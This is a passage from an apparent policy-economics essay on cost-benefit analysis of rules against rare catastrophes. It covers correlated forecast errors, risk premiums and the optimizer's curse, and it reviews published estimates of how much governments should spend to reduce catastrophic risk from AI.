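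Here *A* is the total danger still ahead, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and *w* is the danger from keeping the existing system for a month. Gan measures danger as hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives if none has happened yet. In his main scenario, *A* starts at 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is 0.00235. Each month of an early pause therefore lowers the total hazard by about 0.117. By month 16 of an 18-month development period, a pause at the usual level of safety research would add danger, because the existing system is then much more dangerous and little later danger remains to be reduced.

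These numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, and Gan says they are not estimates. He also points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. If the research doesn't reduce it, the pause only adds exposure.

Gan's results don't support delaying regulation, because his pause stops developers from building more dangerous systems, whereas an agency that delays a rule lets the dangerous work continue. In both cases, time helps only if someone uses it to learn something that reduces the danger or improves a decision. A related model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) suggests that learning first may sometimes gain little. Among the rules Gan tested, fixing the division of computing power before anyone knew how well safety research worked made the outcome only slightly worse, unless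 the safety work also made AI more capable.

An agency that waits should look for information that would change its decision, which may not be about the probability of catastrophe. A rule's cost can matter as much as the danger, and engineers can often study it without waiting for a disaster. Dudley and colleagues report that in 2015 the US Department of Energy thought $15.2 billion might be enough to protect the electricity grid from cyberattacks. After a review a year later, the department estimated that the necessary investment was $350 to $500 billion, at least 23 times as much.

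Trial and error can also provide information, as long as the errors are small. An agency can test whether laboratories detect leaks of a harmless virus, rather than learning from the escape of a dangerous one. The audit rule would produce similar evidence if inspectors recorded near misses and broken safeguards. Firms might hide some incidents, but the resulting errors in the records would have little to do with the assumptions that forecasters share.

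## Do forecast errors cancel out across many regulations?

An agency that acts on a doubtful forecast may get one rule badly wrong, but governments adopt hundreds of rules. The usual defence of judging each by its expected net benefit is that overestimates and underestimates will roughly cancel over the whole programme, which holds only if the errors are close to independent. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* lists this defence as one of two standard arguments for ignoring the risk of individual public projects.

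Suppose a government adopts 50 rules. It expects a net benefit of $2 billion from each, and the errors in these estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 billion. Any single rule then has a 42 percent chance of costing more than it is worth. The expected total is $100 billion, however the errors are related. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the total, in billions of dollars, is

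10 × √(50 × (1 + 49*r*))

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the programme's total net benefit is $71 billion, and there is an 8 percent chance that its costs exceed its benefits. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors raises the standard deviation to $280 billion and the chance to 36 percent.

| Number of rules | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
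| 10 | 26% | 32% | 37% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.0004% | 27% | 36% |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding rules does little to protect against forecast errors. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, the 50 rules give about as much protection as three independent ones. Correlation also makes the programme's best results better. The programme has a 5 percent chance of gaining more than $561 billion and a 5 percent chance of losing more than $361 billion. With independent errors, those thresholds are a gain of $216 billion and a loss of $16 billion.

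For rare disasters, results average out slowly even when the agency knows every probability exactly. If 50 rules each cost $1 billion and each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a $3 trillion loss, the expected net benefit is again $2 billion per rule. But there is a 95 percent chance that the country spends $50 billion and prevents none of these losses. It would need about 2,300 such rules to have a 90 percent chance of preventing at least one.

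### Spreading risk over many people

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind defended the use of expected value with an argument that doesn't require errors to cancel. They wrote that their result holds because the government spreads each investment's risk among a large number of people, "not because the government is able to pool investments" (quoted in Gardner 1979, *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*).

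The mathematics is short. For a small risk, the amount a person would pay to avoid it is roughly

η × (variance of that person's share) / (2 × income)

where η again measures aversion to risk. If *n* people share a project equally, each person's variance is the project's variance divided by *n*². Adding up over *n* people leaves a total that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

The OECD reports an estimate of 1.5 for η from British insurance markets. At that value, if a rule's error of $10 billion is spread evenly over 100 million taxpayers with incomes of $50,000 each, each taxpayer faces an error of $100 and would pay 15 cents to avoid it. The total is $15 million, which is tiny compared with the rule's expected net benefit of $2 billion. For all 50 rules, the cost of risk is about $0.75 billion if the errors are independent and $12 billion if their correlation is 0.3. Shared errors make the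 risk almost sixteen times as costly, but the programme is still worth having if its total expected net benefit is $100 billion.

Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, set out the conditions:

- The government collects all the benefits and pays all the costs, then passes the net result to people through taxes.
- The project's returns are statistically independent of the income people would have without it.
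- Each person's share becomes negligible as the population grows.

Under these conditions a government can discount expected returns at a riskless rate, and the theorem has greatly influenced how governments appraise roads, dams and similar projects. Foldes and Rees think it applies in very few cases. Returns on infrastructure tend to rise and fall with national income, and some costs inevitably fall on small groups. Even if a project's returns are independent of national income, taxes can link them to an individual's income. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* also restricts the result to benefits that are independent of the economy's overall risk. Britain's Treasury ignores the link between benefits and that risk on the grounds that most projects are small compared with the economy, according to the OECD, but many other countries allow for it.

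### When everyone loses at once

Protection from a catastrophe doesn't meet the second and third conditions. It is worth most when incomes have collapsed, so its returns are not independent of income. It is also a public good, meaning that one person's protection takes nothing away from anyone else's. Foldes and Rees point out that each person's benefit from a public good doesn't shrink as the population grows. If a pandemic threatens to halve everyone's income, adding another million people doesn't reduce the threat to each person.

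The OECD gives an example of a farmer who earns £5,000 in a normal year and £4,000 in a year with a flood, which has a 20 percent chance. Flood defences would gain him £350 in a flood year and cost him £100 in any other, so their expected value is −£10. The correction for risk has two parts:

value = expected net benefit − (η/2*Y*) × variance of the net benefit − (η/*Y*) × covariance of the net benefit with income

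Here *Y* is average income, £4,800. With η = 1, the variance term subtracts £3.40 because the payoff from the defences is itself uncertain. The defences pay off when he is poor, so the covariance is negative and the last term adds £15. The defences are therefore worth £1.60 to him, although they lose money on average.

For a large loss, the agency can calculate the premium directly from how much consumption is worth to poorer people. The table shows what an agency should multiply an unlikely loss by, depending on the share of consumption each victim loses.

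| Share of consumption lost | Multiplier, η = 1.5 | Multiplier, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 90% | 4.8 | 10 |

With η = 2, the multiplier is 1/(1 − *z*), where *z* is the share lost. It grows without limit as *z* approaches 1, and the dismal theorem depends on this same property.

The premium is therefore small for many events that people would call catastrophes. A $10 trillion loss is about a tenth of a year's world output, so if everyone bore it in proportion to income, the premium would add only 11 percent to a rule's benefits. If the same loss took 90 percent of consumption from a smaller number of people whom nobody helped, the benefits would be ten times as large as without the premium. In the earlier calculation with a midpoint probability of 1 percent, the licensing rule had a benefit of $16.5 billion and a cost of $40 billion.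 It would need a multiplier of 2.4 to break even, and with η = 2 the multiplier is that high only if victims lose almost 60 percent of their consumption. The multiplier is meant for lost consumption, and applying it to deaths as well would probably count some of people's caution twice, because the value of a statistical life already reflects that caution.

The meaning of the 36 percent also depends on when the rules pay off. If the shared error concerns the size of the hazards, the programme loses money mainly when the hazards turn out smaller than the agency thought. The country has then paid for protection it didn't need, like a household that buys fire insurance and never has a fire. When the hazards turn out larger, all the rules are worth more than expected, just when people most need them. A risk-averse government should count this kind of correlation in the rules' favour.

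The possibility that forecasts share an error should not strengthen the case for a set of rules if the error concerns the rules' costs or how well they work. If every estimate assumes that inspectors can detect dangerous work, and they can't, the country pays for the rules and remains exposed to catastrophe. The possibility of such a failure makes the rules less valuable as insurance.

Uncertain costs also call for a premium when they fall on a few people. Suppose a rule gives 10,000 workers, each earning $50,000, an even chance of losing $20,000 in a year. The expected cost is $100 million. With η = 2, this risk is as bad for each worker as a certain loss of $12,500, so the agency should count $125 million. If the government compensated the workers from general taxes, the premium would almost disappear, because millions of taxpayers would share the loss. The agency should also add a premium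 to costs that are likely to be highest in a recession, or that are large enough to reduce national income noticeably. An agency that adds a premium to the losses a rule prevents but not to comparable losses it causes will approve too many rules.

### The optimizer's curse

All these calculations assume that the $2 billion estimates are right on average for the rules the government adopts. They may not be, even if they are right on average for all the rules it considers.

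Suppose two rules are each worth $5 billion. The agency's estimate for each is equally likely to be $3 billion too high or $3 billion too low, and the errors are independent. At least one estimate is $8 billion in three cases out of four, and both are $2 billion in the remaining case. An agency that picks the rule with the higher estimate therefore expects $6.5 billion on average but gets $5 billion, even though neither estimate is biased.

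James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimated value is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. If all are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, it averages 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. If the standard deviation is $10 billion, those averages are $8.5 billion and $15.4 billion. The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, but more slowly than the original paper stated. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 standard deviations for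 three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, up from the 0.22 in the original paper.

Selection also inflates estimates when the agency never compares rules with each other. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, describes the same effect across many separate decisions between two options. If an agency reviews 100 rules that have no net benefit, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $10 billion, it will approve about 50 of them, with estimates averaging $8 billion. The approved rules' estimated net benefits would total $400 billion, although their true total is zero.

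The best data on the size of the effect come from road building. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, studied 5,610 California highway contracts, most of which went to the lowest bidder. The final costs exceeded the winning bids by $2.77 billion, or 11 percent. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute 67 percent of the overrun to selection and 24 percent to bids that were too low in general, with wide margins of error (49 to 82 percent and 0 to 45 percent). The split relies on 131 contracts with a single bidder, where no selection could occur, and those may have been unusual jobs. Their simulations also show that an analyst who looks only at the chosen projects will attribute the whole shortfall to biased estimates. So if a review of old regulations finds that adopted rules turned out worse than forecast, that alone doesn't show that the agency's analysts exaggerate.

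### Adjusting estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, a view of what such rules are usually worth. When both are normally distributed, the adjusted value is

prior average + *w* × (estimate − prior average)

with *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the rules' true values and *e* is that of the error.

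If rules of this kind are worth $1 billion on average, with a standard deviation of $5 billion, and the error is $10 billion, *w* is 0.2. An estimate of $16 billion falls to $4 billion. A second rule has a lower estimate of $9 billion, but its analysis was more careful and the error is $5 billion. For that rule *w* is 0.5 and the adjusted value is $5 billion, so the agency should prefer it. If the prior and the error model are correct, the adjusted values will be right on average for the rules the agency chooses.

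A prior is hard to find for rules against catastrophe. Records of past rules on machines or exhaust fumes may be a poor guide to a rule on virus research, and the prior matters most when the estimates are least reliable. With *w* at 0.2, an estimate of $2 billion becomes $1.2 billion if the prior average is $1 billion, but −$0.4 billion if the prior average is −$1 billion. A normal prior may also be the wrong shape. If most rules against catastrophe achieve nothing and a few prevent enormous losses, a normal prior will shrink the estimates for those few too much. The agency should at least report the prior at which its decision changes, as it would report a breakeven probability.

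### Ranking rules and deciding whether to act

Shared errors weaken the optimizer's curse when an agency compares similar rules. If the two $5 billion rules always have the same error, both estimates are $8 billion or both are $2 billion, so the higher estimate averages $5 billion. Smith and Winkler describe competing plans for an oil field that all use the same estimate of how much oil it contains. A mistake in that estimate affects every plan, so it does little to make one look better than another.

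Safety rules against the same catastrophe share its probability and loss. The table shows the net benefits of three rules, in billions of dollars, when the expected loss without any rule is $50, $100 or $200 billion. Rule A costs $12 billion and removes 15 percent of the loss, B costs $12 billion and removes 20 percent, and C costs $2 billion and removes 8 percent.

| Expected loss | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
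|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −4.5 | −2 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 200 | 18 | 28 | 14 |

B beats A at every expected loss because it costs the same and removes more. C is much cheaper, so it is the best of the three when the danger is small and the worst when it is large. The ranking by benefit per dollar is C, B, A at every expected loss. An agency with a fixed safety budget could therefore rank its options well even if its forecast is wrong by a factor of two or more.

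But the same forecast also determines whether A and B should be adopted. An agency that believes the expected loss is $100 billion will approve both, and if the true figure is $50 billion, both will cost more than they save. Comparing more safety rules with each other can't reveal this error. The error also distorts comparisons with road safety or clean water rules, because the estimates for those rules don't share it.

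### One mistake, many rules

Suppose the 50 rules each cost $4 billion and address 50 different hazards, and the agency uses one method to estimate all their benefits. If the method estimates benefits of $6 billion per rule but the true figure is $3 billion, the agency adopts all 50 and the country loses a net $50 billion. If the estimate is $3 billion and the true figure is $6 billion, the agency rejects all 50 and the country forgoes $100 billion in net benefits. If the errors were independent, the agency would make both kinds of mistake, but rarely on every rule at once.

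People notice needless rules sooner than they notice underestimated hazards. Firms that pay for needless rules complain, and a later government can repeal them and save the remaining costs. An underestimate can go unnoticed until a disaster happens. If the agency thinks each of the 50 hazards has a 1 percent chance of striking in the next decade, and the hazards are independent, it expects a 40 percent chance of at least one disaster. If the true chance is 5 percent each, the chance of at least one is 92 percent, and several disasters in a decade would expose the error. But if the agency's estimate for each hazard is 0.01 percent and the truth is 0.05 percent, the chance of any disaster rises only from 0.5 to 2.5 percent, and the agency will probably learn nothing.

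A shared mistake is at least easy to fix once someone finds it, because one correction improves all 50 decisions. Before adopting or rejecting a large group of rules, an agency should therefore spend more on checking an assumption they all share than any single rule would justify.

### Does it help to mix forecasts?

A government could try to diversify by choosing rules that depend on different forecasts. Suppose the 50 rules in the original example fall into groups, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between groups. The chance that the programme loses money falls from 36 percent to 31 percent with two groups of 25, and to 23 percent with five groups of 10.

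These gains disappear quickly if the alternative rules are worse. If the government replaces 25 of its rules with 25 from another group that are worth $1 billion each instead of $2 billion, the expected total falls by $25 billion and the chance of a loss is still 36 percent. Under the earlier assumptions about taxpayers, splitting the programme into two groups lowers the cost of risk by only about $6 billion, so the government should not give up more than that in expected benefits. It might reasonably give up more if diversifying ensured that one underestimate could not leave every hazard uncovered, because those losses can carry a large risk premium.

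Diversifying also leads to bad choices if the agency applies different forecasts of the same danger to different rules. Suppose one forecast puts the expected loss from a catastrophe at $200 billion and another puts it at $50 billion. The agency would approve a rule that costs $15 billion and removes a tenth of the loss if it used the higher forecast. It would reject another rule that removes the same share for $6 billion if it used the lower one. If it has no reason to prefer either forecast, it can use their average, $125 billion, for both rules. A tenth of that is $12.5 billion, so it would approve the cheaper rule and reject the more expensive one.

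The agency should therefore combine forecasts of a single danger before it judges any rule, and look for rules that do different things. Inspecting virus laboratories reduces only the danger of an escape. A stock of protective masks would also help in a natural epidemic, so its value depends much less on the forecast of laboratory accidents.

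## What do the calculations say about catastrophe from AI?

A few economists and philosophers have estimated the costs and benefits of preventing a catastrophe from AI, and most conclude that governments should spend far more on prevention. They all had to assume how much the spending would reduce the danger, since nobody has measured that effect.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether the US government should buy a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count only events that would kill at least 5 billion people. These are their costs for ten years:

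| Part of the package | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, such as prototype vaccines | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and work on AI governance | up to $10 billion |

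The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe within the decade by 0.1 percentage points, and they value that reduction in four steps.

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
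2. Across 330 million Americans, that comes to 181,500 expected deaths avoided.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the cost-benefit test. To break even, it would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.062 percentage points. Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is that the package would lower the chance by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. They also try valuing each year of healthy life at $100,000, which is closer to what analysts use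 for medical treatments. With that value and the cautious inputs, the benefit is $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

The result depends mainly on the assumed reduction of 0.1 points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that all fit the current evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim clearer but adds no evidence for it. They also cite estimates of the danger, mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, which combine to 17 percent over the next century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. The calculation doesn't use this figure, which only makes 0.1 points look modest, at about a twentieth of the danger. If the true chance were 0.05 percent per decade, the package would fail the cost-benefit test even if it eliminated the danger.

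The calculation is also less informative about AI than it seems, because AI accounts for only about 3 percent of the package's cost, and pandemics for 94 percent. Shulman and Thornley point out that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost just for the protection they offer against pandemics like COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. So most of the package could be worth funding even if AI were harmless.

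On the same cautious inputs, the $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 10 percent over a century, or about 1 percent per decade at a constant rate, so the spending would need to remove less than a five-hundredth of the risk. The spending is much harder to justify on the estimates of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. They put the chance by 2030 at 0.01 percent for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and at 0.0001 percent for extinction. The chance of 5 billion deaths should lie between the two. The spending would have to remove about 15 percent of the risk to break even at the higher figure, and could not break even at the lower one.

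### Can a package pass while parts of it fail?

Suppose the better half of the package costs $200 billion and achieves 0.08 of the 0.1 points, which is worth $517 billion. The other half also costs $200 billion but achieves only 0.02 points, worth $129 billion. The whole package passes the cost-benefit test, but buying only the first half would yield $71 billion more in net benefits.

This is a serious objection because the benefit in the cautious calculation is only 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley themselves give a reason to expect such differences. In their example, safer research practices would halve the chance that an engineered pathogen starts an outbreak, and wastewater monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. If both chances are 10 percent, the risk of existential catastrophe is 1 percent without either measure. Either measure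 alone lowers it by 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, the other lowers it by only another 0.25.

They reply that the cautious inputs create the problem, and that with more reasonable ones each part would plausibly pass by itself. The arithmetic supports this, since if the total benefit is $8.05 trillion, the weaker half of the package is worth $1.6 trillion and costs $200 billion. But changing the inputs gives up the main advantage of the cautious calculation, which was that a sceptic could accept it. As with the stricter version of the audit rule, an agency should test each part separately. On the cautious inputs, for instance, the wastewater network would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.019 points to pass.

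### A share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers much larger sums. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies pay to avoid one expected death. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but people would be buying a better chance of living out their remaining decades. Spread over ten to twenty years, the payment comes to between 5 and 10 percent of income a year. That is a maximum, because it assumes that the money removes the entire risk.

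Jones compares this with COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), he said that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe already justifies large measures, so people don't need to think it is 90 percent likely before acting.

To estimate how much of the risk the money would remove, Jones uses a formula with diminishing returns. If total spending equals *g* years of GDP, the formula amounts to

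remaining risk = *δ* × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^*g*]

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction without any spending, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and *ξ* is the fraction of this removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. He then looks for the yearly spending at which another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption. He also draws the inputs at random from wide ranges.

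| Input | Main value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending (*δ*) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that spending could remove (*φ*) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Part of that share removed by a year of GDP (*ξ*) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With Jones's main values, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, falling to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent. The average over the random draws is above 8 percent, and in most cases Jones finds that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified. He finds no reason to spend anything in some cases, mainly those that combine a low risk with ineffective spending. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, reports that Jones's best level falls to 5.9 percent of GDP if spending can remove only a fifth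 of the risk, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also value future generations.

These results are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 calculation. With the main values, spending a full year of GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but the spending costs $85,000 per person. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000.

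The March 2025 version of the paper appears to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only about one year of the cost, because it values life in years of consumption but treats the ten years as a single period. If all ten years of spending count as a cost, the first dollar returns about 40 cents with the paper's main parameter values, and the best amount to spend is zero. Some spending would be worthwhile if the initial risk were above about 2.4 percent, or if spending a year of GDP removed more than about 80 percent of the removable risk.

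Jones could still be right that spending 1 percent of GDP is justified. Over ten years it would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would break even if it lowered the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. His formula gives a reduction of only about 0.03 points at the main values, but it may understate what the first measures can achieve. Shulman and Thornley put spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at under $100 million a year, so effective, low-cost measures may still be available. They assume that $400 billion would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points, while Jones's formula gives about 0.005 points for the same sum. Their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, but a gap of about twenty times shows that the effect of spending on risk is very uncertain.

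### Objections to Jones's estimate

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. In slides titled *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" and says economists should not abandon important problems for lack of data, but questions nearly every input.

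The comparison with COVID-19 is weak because people knew how the disease killed and what staying at home cost, while both the danger from AI and the measures against it are much vaguer. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison, though its dangers are also more concrete than AI's. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on preventing climate change. By this comparison, spending 1 percent of GDP on AI would be large but not unprecedented.

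Lashkari also doubts the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, partly because of how it frames its questions. But Jones's main value of 1 percent is well below the survey's median of 5 or 10 percent, so the median could be five times too high without affecting his value.

Lashkari also raises maximin, asking whether society should assume the worst probability in a credible range. As with the licensing rule, caution could favour either choice, depending on whether the agency is more worried about the danger or about wasting money on measures that don't work.

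Another objection is that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life that Jones uses. This is a serious objection for a donor but a less decisive one for a regulator, because the VSL measures what Americans would pay for their own safety.

### How much danger are the benefits worth?

Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether humanity should develop it at all. "P(doom)" is the informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction. Growiec and Prettner consider "transformative" AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people.

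In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, such AI shares human goals and the economy grows about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year. In the bad scenarios, its goals differ from ours, it takes over important decisions, and people die out at once or later. Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk of extinction a planner who cares about human welfare would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk.

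In these calculations, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, even if it is low. If nobody can eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI. That result reverses only if greater wealth can raise welfare without limit, and even then the planner would pay large sums to reduce the risk.

A simplified example shows why the limit matters so much. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 4.5 years of consumption, which is roughly Jones's 180 divided by 40 remaining years. Suppose also that AI will either kill everyone immediately or make everyone permanently richer, and that incomes stay as they are without AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking, where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

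| Income rises to | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 34% | 17% | 10% |
| 1,000 times today's | 61% | 18% | 10% |
| Without limit | 100% | 18% | 10% |

With η = 1, every tenfold rise in income adds the same amount to welfare, so a large enough rise could justify almost any risk. With η = 2, no rise in income can make life more than about 22 percent better than it is today, and the acceptable risk never exceeds 18 percent.

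These percentages are too high if incomes would also grow without AI. Suppose η = 2 and incomes grow by 2 percent a year without AI and 25 percent with it. AI then mainly brings forward wealth that people would eventually have had. If the planner discounts future welfare at 1 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 5 percent. With a discount rate of 0.1 percent, it falls to 0.8 percent, because the planner gives much more weight to the distant future that extinction would destroy.

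Jones notes, however, that in his earlier work on AI, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. The value people place on extra money falls quickly as they get richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, cares only about how long they live and values later years as much as earlier ones would accept up to a 50 percent chance of dying from a treatment that otherwise gave them 80 more years.

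So the acceptable risk could be below 1 percent or above 50 percent, even if everyone agrees on how dangerous AI is. An agency that wants to restrict AI can't ignore the dispute over acceptable risk, but one considering a grant for safety research mostly can, since the grant doesn't require anyone to give up the benefits of AI.

### Research spending and rules that slow AI

Research is the easier case. In October 2025, RAND published a report on the conditions under which different ways to prevent, mitigate and respond to AI risks would be worth their costs. A second RAND study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, followed in March 2026. According to a summary on Society Speaks, a discussion site, it uses breakeven analysis to test whether a large public research programme could be justified under plausible assumptions about the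 risks, benefits and costs of AI.

The result of this test depends heavily on the size of the loss. Suppose the government spends $50 billion over ten years on making AI more trustworthy. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1 trillion, the research would have to lower its probability by 5 percentage points to break even. If the loss would be $10 trillion, 0.5 points would be enough. A catastrophe that killed every American would be a loss of about $4,700 trillion at the Department of Transportation's current VSL, and the research would need to lower its probability by only about 0.001 points.

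Research could also have ordinary benefits. If more reliable AI raised national output by 0.01 percent, the gain would be about $28 billion over the decade. The breakeven reduction for the $1 trillion loss would then fall from 5 points to 2.2.

A rule that slows AI has an extra cost because it delays any benefits AI would bring. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), another RAND study, compares a future in which AI assists people with one in which it acts autonomously. Giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how averse people are to risk.

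At $85,000 of GDP per person and $10 million per life, that means lowering each person's risk of death by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. The tournament's median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 1.1 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.03 percent. Under the superforecasters' estimate, preventing extinction could not by itself justify the cost of a ban on autonomous AI. Under the experts' estimate, it could do so only at the bottom of Sytsma's range, and only if the ban removed nearly all the risk. Supporters of a ban would have to show that it also prevents smaller disasters, or that the economic gains from autonomous AI will be smaller than Sytsma estimates.

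A short delay costs much less. If AI will raise output by 10 percent and a rule postpones this by one year, the delay costs $8,500 per person, so the rule has to lower the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points to justify that cost. AI might also improve medicine. Shulman and Thornley report that 6.45 percent of Americans alive today will die of ordinary causes within ten years, or about 0.65 percent a year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay adds about 0.065 points to each person's risk. To offset both effects, the rule would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.15 points.

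The medical part of this cost doesn't depend on the price put on a life, because it weighs deaths from delay against deaths from catastrophe. The rest does. Both the 10 percent and the tenth of deaths are invented figures. But a shorter delay costs less. If a testing requirement holds back AI by two weeks instead of a year, it needs to lower the risk by only about 0.006 percentage points, plus enough to cover the cost of the tests.

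Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how quickly AI develops, which makes it hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice the way Jones does. If a law requires developers to devote a third of their computing power to safety research, it also slows development. The agency should then count the delay as a cost, even if the requirement is labeled as research.

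### Catastrophes nobody has imagined

All these calculations treat catastrophe as a single event with a single probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think there is a problem even before analysts estimate that probability, because they can't list the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who uses only the first group assumes that nothing worse than past disasters can happen.

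They propose moving disasters from the third group to the second by writing detailed stories about them. The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The American government asks insurers to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. In Carpenter and colleagues' example for AI, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes five vials of it in a laboratory, and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars that 5,000 people ride that morning.

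An agency would write such a scenario and send it to insurance underwriters, who would estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their answers with the evidence from real events, publish the results and write the next scenario. Carpenter and colleagues want different people to do the writing and the estimating. That seems wise, since someone who has written a vivid story may struggle to call it improbable.

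The approach could help most with the share of the danger that a policy would remove, which Shulman and Thornley and Jones had to assume. If a scenario is detailed enough, an expert can say at which step a particular rule would have stopped it. Here is an example with three invented scenarios that can't overlap:

| Scenario | Probability in ten years | Loss | Expected loss | Share the rule prevents | Benefit |
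|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | $2 trillion | $2 billion | 50% | $1 billion |
| B | 0.02% | $10 trillion | $2 billion | 0% | $0 |
| C | 0.5% | $100 billion | $0.5 billion | 80% | $0.4 billion |

The rule removes $1.4 billion of the $4.5 billion expected loss, or 31 percent. Someone who thinks 31 percent is too high can dispute a particular step in scenario A, which is easier than arguing about the overall figure.

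If the estimates for the individual scenarios are right, their sum is also a lower limit on the danger, because it leaves out scenarios nobody has imagined. An agency could test whether a cheap rule passes cost-benefit analysis using only bounds like this one.

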